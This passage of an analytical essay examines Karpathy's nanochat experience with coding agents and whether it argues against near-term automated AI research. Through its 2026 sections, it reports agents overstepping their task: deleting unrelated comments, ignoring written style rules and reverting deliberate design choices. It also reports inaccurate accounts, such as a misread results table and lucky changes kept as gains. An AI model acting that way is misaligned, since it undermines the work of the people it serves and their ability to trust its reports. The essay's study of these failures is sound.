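# Karpathy's nanochat experience as evidence against near-term automated AI research

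## What did Karpathy report about building nanochat with coding agents?

nanochat is a small open-source program that trains a chatbot from start to finish. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released it on 13 October 2025, and wrote the same day that coding agents had been "net unhelpful" in building it. A coding agent is a language model that takes a task in words, then edits files, runs programs and corrects itself. Karpathy had tried two of the leading ones, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

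Karpathy's complaint drew attention because it concerned code that trains language models. Some forecasters expect automated AI research before long, with AI systems doing the work of AI researchers, from choosing experiments to writing the code and judging the results. Some of them expect this to lead to an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress in which AI systems improve AI and each improvement speeds up the next. Systems that automate AI research would have to write this kind of code, and Karpathy, an expert, reported that agents were bad at it. People who doubted early automation cited his report as evidence.

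Karpathy's background and views also give his report weight. According to 杨 (2026), in *卡帕西辟谣：我没从Anthropic离职*, he earned a doctorate at Stanford, joined OpenAI's founding team in 2015, spent five years as Tesla's director of AI, returned to OpenAI, and started his own education company, Eureka Labs, in 2024. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic to set up a team that uses Claude to speed up research on training. Caixin's *【商圈】超级科技网红卡帕希* (2026) describes him as a believer in AI coding since the start of the ChatGPT era, and credits him with the term "vibe coding", which means telling a model what you want and accepting the code mostly without reading it.

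### The program

nanochat covers every stage of building a language model, while most published code covers only one. A tokenizer first cuts text into short pieces and gives each piece a number. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece, by default on about 24 gigabytes of web text. It then trains on 568,000 conversations, multiple-choice questions and school maths problems, a stage Karpathy calls midtraining, before fine-tuning on about 21,000 more examples. Willison (2025) listed these figures in *nanochat* on the day of release. An optional reinforcement learning stage trains the model further on maths by rewarding correct answers. The program also tests the model, writes a report card on it, and puts up a web page where the user can chat with it.

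Training a nanochat model is cheap by the standards of the field. The project's README, Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), puts the rent for a machine with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs at $24 an hour. The sample run took 3 hours and 51 minutes, hence the project's slogan about the best ChatGPT that $100 can buy. The resulting model has about 561 million parameters. Karpathy compares talking to it with talking to a kindergartener, and even after reinforcement learning it solved under 8% of the problems on a standard test of school maths. Training for about twelve hours, at a cost of about $300, produces a model slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

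nanochat's code runs to 8,304 lines in 44 files and is meant to be read. It is the final project of a course that Eureka Labs is developing, and Karpathy advised students to keep the code open on one monitor and rebuild it on the other without copying and pasting. The README therefore rules out "giant configuration objects, model factories, or if-then-else monsters". It also includes a request for a volunteer to maintain the repository, whose duties include turning away vibe-coded contributions. Even an addition that works can make nanochat worse if it makes the program longer or harder to follow.

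### The reply on X

Karpathy first commented on this when someone on X asked how much of the code he had written by hand. He replied that it was "basically entirely hand-written (with tab autocomplete)". He had tried Claude and Codex agents "a few times", but they "just didn't work well enough at all". His tentative explanation was that "possibly the repo is too far off the data distribution". A thread on the programming forum Hacker News preserves the exchange.

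Autocomplete suggests the next piece of code as a person types, and the person either presses the tab key to accept it or keeps typing. Code is off-distribution when it is unlike most of the model's training data, so patterns the model learned from that data may lead it to make mistakes.

Programmers on Hacker News disagreed about Karpathy's reply. One thought that people who believe human-level AI is close might want to temper their expectations. Simon Willison, who had blogged about the release, was not surprised. He saw little reason to expect much help from agents when the aim was to write 8,000 lines that were as tight as possible and good for teaching. Another commenter doubted Karpathy's explanation, since the mathematics of language models is well understood and nanochat contains little that is new in that respect. That objection is fair, because Karpathy did not say how the repository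 was unusual. He also gave no more detail about his attempts than that he had tried "a few times".

### The interview

Karpathy discussed nanochat a day or two after its release, in a conversation that the podcaster Patel published on 17 October as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said the project had taken him a bit more than a month. He sorted programmers into three groups by how they now work. Some refuse to use language models and write everything themselves, which he thought was probably a mistake by then. Some write much of the code but let autocomplete fill in the rest. He put himself in this group because the programmer stays "very much the architect". Others type a request and let an agent carry it out.

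Karpathy said agents were very good at boilerplate, the routine code that programs of a given type all share, because the internet is full of examples. But he said nanochat was "not boilerplate code". Everything in it had to be arranged precisely, and the agents kept misreading it because they had "too much memory" of the usual ways of doing things. The commenter's objection therefore misses his point, which was that the program's structure was unusual, not its mathematics.

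Patel asked for an example, and Karpathy chose the way nanochat shares work among its eight GPUs. Each GPU holds a copy of the model and processes a different batch of text. Training adjusts numbers in the model called weights. In the backward pass, each GPU computes a gradient for every weight, which measures how its copy's error would change if that weight moved a little. A second routine, the optimizer, then uses the gradients to change the weights.

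Each GPU processes different text, so the gradients differ. For example, one GPU might compute a gradient of 2 for a weight while another computes 4. If each used its own gradient, their copies of the model would change by different amounts and no longer match, so both have to use the average, 3. With eight GPUs, the program has to average the gradients for hundreds of millions of weights at every training step.

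PyTorch, the software library nanochat runs on, has a standard tool for this called DistributedDataParallel, or DDP. The programmer wraps the model in DDP, which, according to PyTorch's description, splits the data across the devices and averages the gradients during the backward pass. Karpathy left DDP out and averaged the gradients later, inside the optimizer's step. In his version, each GPU updates a share of the weights. It receives the averaged gradients for that share only, computes the new values and sends them to the other GPUs. In the small example, the first GPU would receive the 3, update the weight and send the result to the second. Both copies still end up the same, and each GPU saves memory because it keeps the optimizer's running records only for its own share.

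The agents kept trying to bring DDP back, and Karpathy said they "couldn't get past that". In most multi-GPU training code, a missing DDP container would be a serious bug, because nothing else would keep the copies in sync. Karpathy's routine already did this, so adding the container would average 3 and 3 to get 3 again, while creating a second round of traffic between the GPUs and more code for students to understand.

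Others reported similar behaviour. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger thezvi thought it reasonable for a model to start by assuming that almost nobody writes their own version of DDP. But he faulted the models for not retaining corrections, and he had seen them repeat the same unwanted changes in his own use. On Hacker News, a programmer with unusual mathematical code described correcting a model that had replaced a key formula with the textbook one, only to see it make the same swap a few edits later. The programmer had started leaving comments in capital letters that forbade any change to the next line. These are anecdotes, but they come from different people and different code, which makes it less likely that the DDP episode was a one-off.

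Patel asked why a model couldn't simply add a technique to nanochat on request, since the techniques come from published papers and often have public code. "They know, but they don't fully know," Karpathy answered. He thought the models had some knowledge of the techniques but couldn't fit them into this particular repository, with its own style and assumptions.

Karpathy's remaining complaints were about style and maintenance. The agents wrapped code in try-catch statements, which intercept errors so that the program can keep running. A company running software for customers may well want that, but Karpathy was content to have his code rely on certain assumptions and did not want the extra lines. He said the agents also bloated the code and several times used deprecated interfaces, which are ways of calling a library that its makers plan to retire. He could clean all this up, but then the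 exercise was "not net useful". He was weighing the time saved against the time lost, so the agents may still have produced plenty of working code.

Karpathy also found it tiresome to describe in English what he wanted from an agent. If he went to the right place in the file and typed the first few letters, autocomplete could usually fill in the rest, and he called this a very high-bandwidth way of specifying code. An expert who already knows what the next line should be gets less from an agent than someone who doesn't, however good the agent is.

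### Where AI did help

Karpathy used autocomplete throughout and said its suggestions were right most of the time. He also delegated some tasks more fully, such as the code that writes nanochat's report card, which he partly vibe-coded. That code was close to boilerplate, and mistakes in it would do little harm.

The tokenizer is a more interesting case because it is a core part of the program. Karpathy wanted a faster version in Rust, a language he was fairly new to, and he let a model write some of it. He felt safe doing so because he already had a Python version that he fully understood, and tests to check the new code against. He added that models have a great deal of Rust code to learn from. Unlike in the DDP case, the model was doing a familiar kind of work, the right answer was known in advance, and the model knew the language better than Karpathy did.

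For harder questions, Karpathy used GPT-5 Pro, which was OpenAI's strongest model at the time and which he nicknamed the oracle. When he had twenty minutes, he would paste in the whole repository with his question, and the answers were often "surprisingly good compared to what existed a year ago". The README recommends a similar approach to users and describes being able to fit the whole program into a single question as an advantage of nanochat's small size.

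A coding agent did useful work on nanochat in the project's first days, but for Willison rather than Karpathy. Willison wanted to run a model that another user had trained, on a Mac without the Nvidia hardware it was built for. He gave Claude Code the files and let it "hack around" until it had a working script. The script didn't need to be elegant, and it was easy to check whether it ran.

### "Slop" and "amazing"

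The most quoted lines of the interview come from the end of Karpathy's answer about published techniques. Just after praising GPT-5 Pro, he said, "Overall, the models are not there." He said the industry was making too big a jump and pretending that "this is amazing, and it's not. It's slop." He wondered whether companies talked this way to raise money. He soon added, "The models are amazing. They still need a lot of work." Autocomplete was his "sweet spot" for now, though he would use an agent for some types of code.

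The two judgements are compatible because they are about different things. thezvi applies "slop" to vibe coding, which fits the passage's focus on how much work one can hand over and what the industry claims about that. He also suspected that Karpathy's bar for "not slop" was very high, and that the problems Karpathy works on are unusually hard for models.

Later accounts left out much of this. *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* (Roytburg, 2025) put "The models are not there" in its headline, but further down it also included "The models are amazing". Karpathy used AI autocomplete throughout and gave part of the tokenizer to a model, but Gizmodo reported that he wrote nanochat by hand because AI tools could not do what he needed. He had coined the term "vibe coding" and, as Gizmodo recalled, originally recommended it for "throwaway weekend projects", whereas nanochat was meant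 to last and to teach. Some readers still enjoyed what they saw as the irony of him now finding vibe coding useless.

Karpathy did find AI useful for coding, contrary to the common reading. At the start of the interview he called Claude and Codex "extremely impressive" and said that he used them daily. When he later said that agents "just don't work" and would need about a decade, he meant something closer to an employee or intern, able to use a computer as people do and to remember what it has learned. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, noted that nobody was going to get such a replacement for a human worker in 2025, but that coding agents that run tools in a loop had already arrived. Karpathy's complaint about nanochat concerned how those existing tools performed on one unusual program.

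## Why was this taken as evidence against early automation of AI research?

Karpathy's complaint mattered to forecasters because most stories of early automation begin with coding. The best-known is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that trains models to help with its own research. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 lets the company improve its algorithms 50% faster than its staff could without AI. In January 2027, Agent-2 can triple the pace. It designs and carries out experiments almost as well as the top human experts, but it is much weaker at deciding what to study.

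Agent-3, a superhuman coder, follows in March 2027. It can do any coding task that a leading lab's best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. But algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as without AI, because coding is only part of the work. If a project spends half its time on writing code and half on choosing experiments and waiting for results, instant coding only doubles its speed. OpenBrain then has its new coders build training exercises for the skills Agent-3 lacks, such as choosing experiments. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's writers, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that in the scenario AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

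The scenario is set in 2027 because its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, still considered that the single most likely year, but the writers thought events would probably take longer. Alexander described the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast one, meaning they saw about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly. The LessWrong post *Comments on AI 2027* lists the project forecasters' median dates for a superhuman coder as 2028, 2030 and 2033. Whatever the date, coding comes first in the chain, so a lasting weakness in coding would delay everything after it.

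### How the interview connected the two

Patel made the connection right after Karpathy described his trouble with the agents. He said people see Claude Code build a whole application from scratch and imagine a thousand or a million such programmers inside OpenAI or DeepMind, "finding little architectural tweaks". He was referring to applications that store and retrieve records, which programmers have written countless times. But Karpathy had just told him that agents were "asymmetrically worse" at the work an intelligence explosion would need. Patel thought this was quite relevant to whether anything like the AI 2027 scenario would happen soon.

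Karpathy agreed, and said Patel was pointing to the reason his own "timelines are a bit longer". He said that models were not very good at writing code that nobody had written before, and that people who build AI models are trying to write such code.

It is hard to dispute that success with routine applications is poor evidence of success in AI research, since the two call for different code. But this part of the inference doesn't settle when AI research will be automated. Concluding that automation will come late also requires knowing how long the models' weakness at research code will last.

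Patel then suggested that the models resembled earlier aids such as compilers, which made programmers more productive without causing an intelligence explosion. Karpathy said he found it hard to tell where AI begins. Code editors, syntax highlighting, compilers and search engines had all sped up the people who built the next tools, and he saw AI as a continuation of this. He described an "autonomy slider" that moves gradually as programmers hand over more of the low-level work. Later in the interview, Patel asked whether a million copies of Karpathy would greatly speed up AI progress. Karpathy said yes, but called it "business as usual" because he thought an intelligence explosion had already been under way for decades. He said computers and mobile phones had spread so slowly that their effect couldn't be seen in economic growth figures, and he expected the same of AI.

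The newsletter Understanding AI used this view to argue against the idea that AI is about to start improving itself. It pointed out that Meta had already used its Llama 2 models in more than 30 places to filter or generate training data for Llama 3, and predicted that people would go on overseeing such work for many years. thezvi replied that one could look at computing this way, but that it was not obvious what followed. A reader of thezvi added that earlier technologies did raise growth when they increased the number of minds having ideas. An AI that does research would also increase that number, unlike a compiler. The history of programming tools is therefore weak evidence about what happens once a tool can do the programmer's whole job, and nanochat shows only how much of that job AI could do in October 2025.

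### The ten-year estimate

Much of the reaction concerned Karpathy's broader claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was a decade away. He defines AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. Roytburg's Fortune article (2025) quoted one chief executive who thought that if the interview did not pop the AI bubble, nothing would. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, put the interview on a list of recent setbacks. In *The last few months have been devastating* (2025), he wrote that anyone who expects the current approach to come close to AGI is "delusional".

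Besides nanochat, Karpathy based his estimate of a decade on abilities he found missing outside coding, such as general computer use, and on about 15 years of watching predictions in the field turn out right or wrong. He thought the problems were solvable but difficult, and said "it just feels like a decade to me". Someone could reject that figure and still accept his account of how agents handled nanochat. AI might also automate AI research well before it could do every other job.

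Karpathy placed himself in the middle of the debate in a post on X on 18 October, the day after the interview came out. He called his timelines "5-10X pessimistic" compared with those at AI house parties in San Francisco or on Twitter, but still "quite optimistic" beside the growing number of AI deniers and sceptics. If his estimate was ten years, people at those parties expected AGI in one or two. thezvi made the same calculation and thought the parties must be crazy, since most people he followed expected AGI in four to ten years.

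Forecasters also took Karpathy's view of coding agents seriously. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked on the AI 2027 timelines, had predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long as the other forecasters expected. It argued that leading labs might prefer selling products to spending most of their resources on AI for internal research. In *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025), FutureSearch wrote that for AI experts Karpathy's view was "a better counterargument to short timelines than ours". The article did not defend his view further. It then reviewed what the labs had been doing, and found that Anthropic was focused on speeding up its research while OpenAI had moved towards consumer products.

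### The argument in four premises

Neither Karpathy nor Patel set the argument out in full. It needs four premises:

1. Automating AI research requires agents to write code unlike the code that already exists.
2. nanochat is a fair sample of such code.
3. Agents were not useful on nanochat.
4. The weakness will last for years.

### Does AI research need unfamiliar code?

Some AI research clearly requires code unlike anything already published, such as the first implementation of a new training method. But researchers also need programs that load data, launch runs and plot results, and these are much alike from one project to the next. Karpathy expected progress to come mostly from many modest gains in data, hardware, software and algorithms, with none dominating, which he summarized as "everything plus 20%." Some of those gains come from making an existing routine faster without changing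 its output, and a model had already helped him do that with the tokenizer.

A defender of the argument can answer that code can be unfamiliar without containing a new idea. The trouble Karpathy described in fitting published techniques into nanochat could arise in a lab whenever researchers add a known method to code that differs from the public versions. The premise then still holds, but it is about fitting code into an unusual setting, which is a more ordinary skill than invention and probably easier to train.

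Good coding alone would not be enough to automate AI research. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (January 2026), Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, noted that AI companies do much besides software engineering, so other work could soon hold research back even if coding took no effort. He added that improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so a lab might need a great deal of AI help just to keep its old pace. These reasons to expect slow automation do not depend on what Karpathy said about nanochat.

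### Is nanochat a fair sample?

Building nanochat involved little research. Karpathy said he was not sure he had learned anything from it. He already had the design in his head, and the rest was "mechanically building it" and making it clean enough for students. The methods came from published work. As far as he reported, he did not ask the agents to suggest experiments or interpret results, so their failure is not evidence about their research judgement, meaning their skill at choosing experiments and telling real results from misleading ones.

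Karpathy also judged the code by a standard that a lab has little reason to share. nanochat had to be short and readable, so an unnecessary error check counted against an agent even if the program ran perfectly. A researcher who wants to test an idea quickly may be happy with an ugly script. thezvi counted Karpathy's experience as "relevant evidence for longer timelines", and thought people risked overestimating how far vibe coding had come. But he too allowed for Karpathy's high bar and unusually hard problems.

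These points weaken the premise considerably, but they don't address the DDP episode, in which agents kept restoring a standard tool that Karpathy had deliberately replaced. They did this even though they could read his replacement in the code. If an agent cannot accept an unconventional approach that is already written and working, it should have even more trouble with an idea that exists only in a researcher's description.

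In nanochat the extra container would only have been wasteful, but the same mistake could do more harm in a lab. If a researcher is testing a new way of combining gradients, and an agent working on another part of the program puts the standard method back, the experiment will compare the standard method with itself. The researcher will then see no difference and drop an idea that might have worked.

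This is the best case for treating nanochat as a sample of research code, but it doesn't cover every new idea. The agents were drawn to DDP so strongly because nearly everyone uses it. An idea with no standard counterpart would not trigger the same habit, although most new ideas in AI do modify something standard. nanochat is best seen as a fair test of whether agents could stick to an unusual design.

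### Did Karpathy show that agents were not useful?

Karpathy's evidence is one person's impression after "a few" attempts that he barely described. For example, he did not say whether he had told the agents in writing to leave his gradient routine alone. A different programmer, or Karpathy with another week of practice, might have gotten more useful work from them.

The result also depends on Karpathy's own speed as a programmer. Few people could have written nanochat as quickly as he did, so an agent that was unhelpful to him overall might still help a slower programmer.

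Yet an expert doing real work can notice failures that a benchmark misses. Many coding benchmarks run an agent's program against a set of tests. Adding DDP to nanochat would have left the averaged gradients unchanged, so a test of the training results could pass even though the agent had misunderstood the design. Such a test also wouldn't penalise needless error checks or extra lines, which somebody would have to read the code to notice.

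Benchmarks can also make agents look better by comparing them with people who are new to the code. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks that a model completes half the time, with length defined as the time a human professional needs. Wiblin (2026) pointed out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that those professionals haven't worked on the code before. He thought it plausible that somebody who worked on it every day could finish some of the tasks in a tenth of the time. Karpathy had that kind of familiarity with nanochat, as a lab's engineers do with their own code. His report is a poor measurement, but it addresses whether an agent saves time for people who already know the program well, which is closer to what a lab would want to know.

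### Would the weakness last?

The argument is weakest where it draws conclusions about future agents from Karpathy's experience with those of October 2025. AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, also describes unreliable agents that year. In its account of mid-2025, social media is full of stories about bungled tasks, even as coding agents sometimes save their users hours or days. Karpathy's trouble with DDP is consistent with that account. The scenario's superhuman coder arrives seventeen months after the interview, so the argument depends on how much agents could improve in that time.

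Models had been improving quickly. According to Wiblin, the length of tasks they could complete on METR's measure doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months after that. Doubling every four months for seventeen months would make the tasks about nineteen times as long. The measure uses cleanly specified tasks, so it does not show how fast agents were getting better at respecting an unusual design. But given this trend, it would be odd to assume without a reason that they would stop improving for years.

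Karpathy thought the models relied too heavily on what they had memorised, and that agents might do better on unusual work "if they had less knowledge or less memory". He wanted researchers to find ways to reduce a model to a "cognitive core" that keeps its problem-solving ability but loses much of its knowledge. If he was right, more training of the usual kind might not fix the DDP problem. thezvi doubted that knowledge gets in the way at all. He complained instead that models could not take in being told that a programmer had done something unusual. Better training in following corrections might fix that without removing any knowledge. The nanochat episode fits both explanations.

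A lab can also change which code is unusual for its models by changing their training data. In the scenario, OpenBrain trains its models on its own large codebases and generates practice data wherever it finds a weakness, such as in an obscure programming language. Such a model would handle the company's house style as well as today's models handle PyTorch. It would still have no examples of an idea that a researcher thought of this morning, and it could default to the house style as Karpathy's agents kept defaulting to DDP. Training on a lab's own code should therefore help most with everyday engineering and least with the newest experiments.

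Daniel Miessler, who writes about security and AI, disagreed with Karpathy about when AGI will arrive but did not discuss the agents' trouble with nanochat. In *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline* (2025), Miessler accepted what Karpathy said about the limits of language models but argued that the software around them matters more. He guessed that Claude Code was about five times better than the bare models at helping developers when it launched, and many times better again less than ten months later, mostly because engineers had improved how it managed information and coordinated its work. He expected AGI, which he defined as AI systems that can replace ordinary knowledge workers, before 2028.

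Claude Code was one of the tools Karpathy tried on nanochat, so good surrounding software had not prevented the failures. But Miessler's point is a reason not to assume the failures would persist, because a company can improve that software within weeks, without waiting for a new model. Karpathy had offered no evidence that the problem would take years to fix, and by December 2025 he had sharply revised his opinion of coding agents.

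## What happened when agents were set to work on nanochat in 2026?

In a post that Willison quoted on 26 February 2026, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though with "a number of asterisks". He credited better models, which stayed coherent and kept working through long tasks. In March he told the podcast No Priors that he had probably not typed a line of code since December.

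The post is consistent with Karpathy's October report that agents did not work at the time, but it means the report no longer describes what agents can do. The argument against early automation depended on agents staying weak for years, and Karpathy now thought most of that weakness had gone within months. However, he was writing about programming in general, and agents were still giving him trouble on nanochat itself.

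### An overnight test

By then Karpathy had turned nanochat into a speed competition. The leaderboard in the *nanochat* README tracks the "time to GPT-2", which is how long a machine with eight H100 GPUs takes to train a model that outscores GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests. At the end of January that time was 3.04 hours, and the run cost about $73. OpenAI's original GPT-2 training run took a week and cost about $43,000.

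In early February the researcher Yuchen Jin tested whether agents could lower that time without help. gu-log's blog post *Karpathy's Honest Take* describes the test and Karpathy's reply. Jin gave Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3 each a copy of the code and left them to work overnight. The agents read the code, tried ideas on small benchmarks, wrote plans and launched full training runs. Opus cut training from 174.42 to 171.40 minutes. A compiler setting gave a 1.3% improvement, an optimizer setting gave 0.3%, and better memory management saved a gigabyte. Codex used the GPUs more fully but produced a worse model, probably because it ran out of space in its context window.

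Opus had saved less than 2%. On the leaderboard, a 5 February entry under Karpathy's name saved about nine minutes with a single change, processing more text at each training step.

Karpathy replied to Jin that he had tried to use agents this way "and basically failed". He was wary of gains like the one from the compiler, because such a setting can make training 1% faster while adding half an hour of preparation, and he didn't trust a model to detect or report the delay. He also pointed to a line that converts numbers to a more precise format before the program computes the model's error. Deleting it saves time and memory, but he had put it there deliberately, and only a controlled experiment could show whether the model does as well without it. As with DDP in October, an agent could undo a deliberate choice by changing the code without checking why he had written it that way.

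He had trouble with simpler tasks too. Opus deleted comments unrelated to its task. It also ignored the style rules he had written for it in a file, although it could correctly list its violations when he asked. So the lack of a written instruction is unlikely to explain everything that went wrong in October. Opus also misread a table of results, naming 12 as the best value for a setting when the table clearly showed that 20 was best. For research, this is the most worrying of his examples, because anyone who trusted the summary would have used the wrong value in the next experiment.

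Even so, Karpathy found the agents "still incredibly net useful" when he gave them well-defined tasks and supervised them.

### Eight agents and a false discovery

Later in February, Karpathy gave a small research problem to eight agents, four running Claude and four running Codex, with a GPU each. They had to remove a component called the logit softcap from nanochat without making the model worse. A language model scores every possible next piece of text, and the softcap squeezes the scores so that none can pass a limit. With a cap of 15, a score of 1 hardly changes, while a score of 100 comes out just under 15. Karpathy tried letting the agents work independently, and also tried having a "chief scientist" agent hand out tasks to junior ones.

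In *Karpathy's multi-agent research org experiment*, Rhodes quotes Karpathy as saying that the agents were "very good at implementing any given well-scoped and described idea" but did not come up with good ideas themselves. They ran variations that made little sense, skipped strong baselines, and did not control for each model's training time or compute.

One agent, for example, concluded that widening the network (increasing its hidden size) lowers validation loss, the model's prediction error on text kept out of its training. This is true but almost useless to a researcher. When a model sees fresh text at every step, a larger network will nearly always predict better after the same number of steps, but each step also takes more computing. If the wider network needs twice as long per step, the original could complete 2,000 steps in the time the wider one takes to complete 1,000, and might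 end up with the lower loss. The agent had not allowed for this, so it had shown only that more computing produces a better model. Karpathy had to explain the mistake.

Unlike the October complaints, this was evidence about the agents' research judgement, not their coding.

### How autoresearch works

In early March Karpathy released autoresearch, a set-up that makes most of these decisions for the agent in advance. The README of Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) describes a simplified version of nanochat's training code that runs on one GPU. A person writes instructions in a text file, and the agent then repeats four steps:

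1. It edits the training program, a single file that contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop. It can change anything there, but it must leave the data and the scoring code alone.
2. It trains a model for exactly five minutes.
3. It measures validation loss in bits per byte, which doesn't depend on how the tokenizer cuts up the text, so that it can compare quite different designs.
4. It keeps the change if the loss went down and discards it otherwise.

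At this pace an agent gets through about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred while its owner sleeps.

The fixed time limit rules out the false discovery about wider networks. A wider network completes fewer training steps in five minutes, so it reaches a lower loss only if the extra width more than makes up for the lost steps. Karpathy had controlled for training time when he designed the loop, so the agent no longer needed the judgement to do so itself.

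### What the agent found

Karpathy left an agent working on a 12-layer nanochat model for about two days. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, as Kahn reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026). Karpathy then tried the changes on a 24-layer model. According to Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (2026), a newsletter that summarised his post, the changes also worked there and together cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or about 11%.

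Some of the changes corrected Karpathy's oversights. He told No Priors that he had forgotten to apply weight decay to the value embeddings. Weight decay pulls weights slightly towards zero during training, and the value embeddings are an extra table of learned numbers that feeds into the model's attention layers. He had also not properly tuned two settings that control how quickly the optimizer discounts past gradients. Other changes adjusted the attention layers and the weights' starting values. Karpathy had not expected the experiment to work. He had two decades of experience and thought he had already tuned the code fairly well.

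For a second round, he told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a community project that competes to train a small GPT model as fast as possible. This round brought the time down to 1.65 hours, a record that RepoPilot dates to 14 March. The two rounds together saved 22 minutes, or 18%. Shortly before them, switching to a better collection of training text had saved 44 minutes, a change the leaderboard credits to Karpathy and another contributor. An agent in the published version of autoresearch could not have made that change, because it is not allowed to alter the data.

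An agent that runs hundreds of trials and keeps whatever scores better will keep some changes that were merely lucky. In simonpure's Hacker News thread, a reader noticed that the last "improvement" in Karpathy's published chart was a change of random seed from 42 to 137. The seed determines the random numbers used in training, so a new one can shift the result a little without making the method better. In hopechong's thread *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (2026), one reader asked whether the changes suited only a particular combination of model, data and hardware. Another pointed out that a five-minute test might favour a change that speeds up early learning but makes the final model worse.

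The 24-layer result is good evidence that the first round's gains weren't just luck or faster progress early in training. That model trained for nearly two hours, and Karpathy judged it by its score on the 22 tests, not by the loss the agent had been trying to lower. But it was a nanochat model, so the result is weak evidence about whether the same changes would help with a different design.

### Was it only tuning?

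Several critics objected that autoresearch reinvents hyperparameter tuning, the search for good values of settings such as the learning rate. Researchers automated that search long ago. One standard method, Bayesian optimisation, uses the results so far to choose which values to try next. A commenter in hopechong's thread argued that Bayesian optimisation would have found the vast majority of the agent's changes much faster, and that nobody needs a language model "to find a better batch size or learning rate".

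Karpathy answered in both threads. He said that an agent can rewrite any part of the code and learns from each experiment, so it can find a good value for a setting without trying a whole grid of them. He accepted that many of the early changes were tuning. He said the models seemed "cagy" and "scared" when a problem was too open-ended, and he called the lack of novel research "half capability issue and half skill issue", meaning the skill of the people instructing the agents, including himself.

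His best evidence came from the second round, when the agent did more tuning and also wrote new code for two features of modded-nanogpt, both of which helped. The smear gate mixes a little information from the previous piece of text into each new one, and the backout connection lets the model subtract an earlier layer's output before predicting.

The critics are probably right about most of the individual changes. But Bayesian optimisation needs someone to list the settings to search, and Karpathy might well have left out the value embeddings' weight decay, since he had forgotten about it. The commenter also offered no direct comparison to support the claim about speed.

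The two borrowed features matter more for the October argument, because Karpathy doubted then that models could fit published techniques into nanochat. Five months later, an agent took two techniques from another project and got them working, though Karpathy had to tell it where to look. Neither technique was the agent's own idea, but fitting in a known technique doesn't require a new one.

Tuning is also much of what people do on code like this. METR (2026) classified all 77 records set in the modded-nanogpt contest between May 2024 and March 2026, during which training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Of the 31-fold speed-up, about 21-fold came from ideas that METR rated shallow or moderate, such as adopting a newly released library. AI agents shared credit for four records, none of which contained a deep idea, but METR found them much like a random sample of recent human records.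 One agent noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months. METR warned that four records are too few to show whether agents' ideas are shallower, and that nobody knows how many failures preceded them or how closely people directed the work.

Agents have since done better on a related contest that allows changes mainly to the optimizer and its settings. Prime Intellect reported in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) that its agents had made about 10,000 runs. By then, Claude Code's entry reached the target loss in 2,930 training steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

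### Better models or a better-defined task?

In October Karpathy wanted clean code that followed his own design. Autoresearch measures only whether the loss went down, and an agent can lower it with code he would dislike, or without understanding why he arranged the rest of the program as he did. The published version also leaves out multi-GPU training, including the gradient routine that the agents kept misreading. Autoresearch's success therefore doesn't show that an agent could have written nanochat to Karpathy's satisfaction. By March the nanochat README also had a rule that changes must work at every model size, and a request that contributors disclose any substantial AI-written parts they did not fully understand.

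Between October and February, Karpathy went from calling supervised agents "net unhelpful" on nanochat to calling them "incredibly net useful". Better models are the most likely reason, and he gave that explanation for the change in programming generally. But he had also had months of practice, and may have become better at choosing which tasks to give the agents.

The task changed more than the models did between early February and early March. Opus 4.6 was in use in both months, yet unsupervised work on nanochat went from basically failing to producing an 11% gain. Karpathy had added a time limit, a single measure and scoring code that the agent could not change. The choice of model still mattered. When Jin tried autoresearch, Opus 4.6 kept going for more than 12 hours and 118 experiments, while GPT-5.4 failed to follow the instruction to loop forever.

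A clear measure also helped on quite different code. Willison describes how Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, used a variant of autoresearch on Liquid, a program that fills in web page templates. Hundreds of people had worked on Liquid over 20 years, but about 120 experiments made it 53% faster on its benchmarks. Willison thought this would have been impossible without Liquid's 974 automated tests, which let the agent check whether it had broken anything.

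Karpathy made the same distinction in his No Priors interview. He thought autoresearch was extremely well suited to anything with an objective measure that is easy to evaluate, and useless where results can't be evaluated. Working with agents felt to him like talking to "an extremely brilliant PhD student" and a "10-year-old" at once. He explained that labs train models by rewarding results they can verify, such as passing a test, so the models improve much less at "softer" skills, such as working out what a user intended and knowing when to ask a question. Those skills would have helped in October, when an agent could have asked why nanochat had no DDP container before trying to add one. He still got frustrated with agents "all the time", and warned that automating too much too soon would be "net not useful".

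Karpathy still expected every leading lab to use the method, with swarms of agents tuning small models and then trying the most promising ideas on larger ones, and people contributing "on the edges". Kahn pointed out that the agent had been improving a much smaller model rather than itself, and that the training program was only 630 lines long, far shorter than those of the leading labs. Karpathy agreed that the work would be "a lot more complex at scale" but called the remaining problems "just engineering".

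## Does evidence from AI laboratories bear the argument out?

Karpathy's complaint would count most against early automation if agents failed in the same way inside the companies that build leading models. Before he released nanochat, researchers had tested agents on a similar small program under controlled conditions, and the results were largely consistent with his complaint.

### A controlled test from 2025

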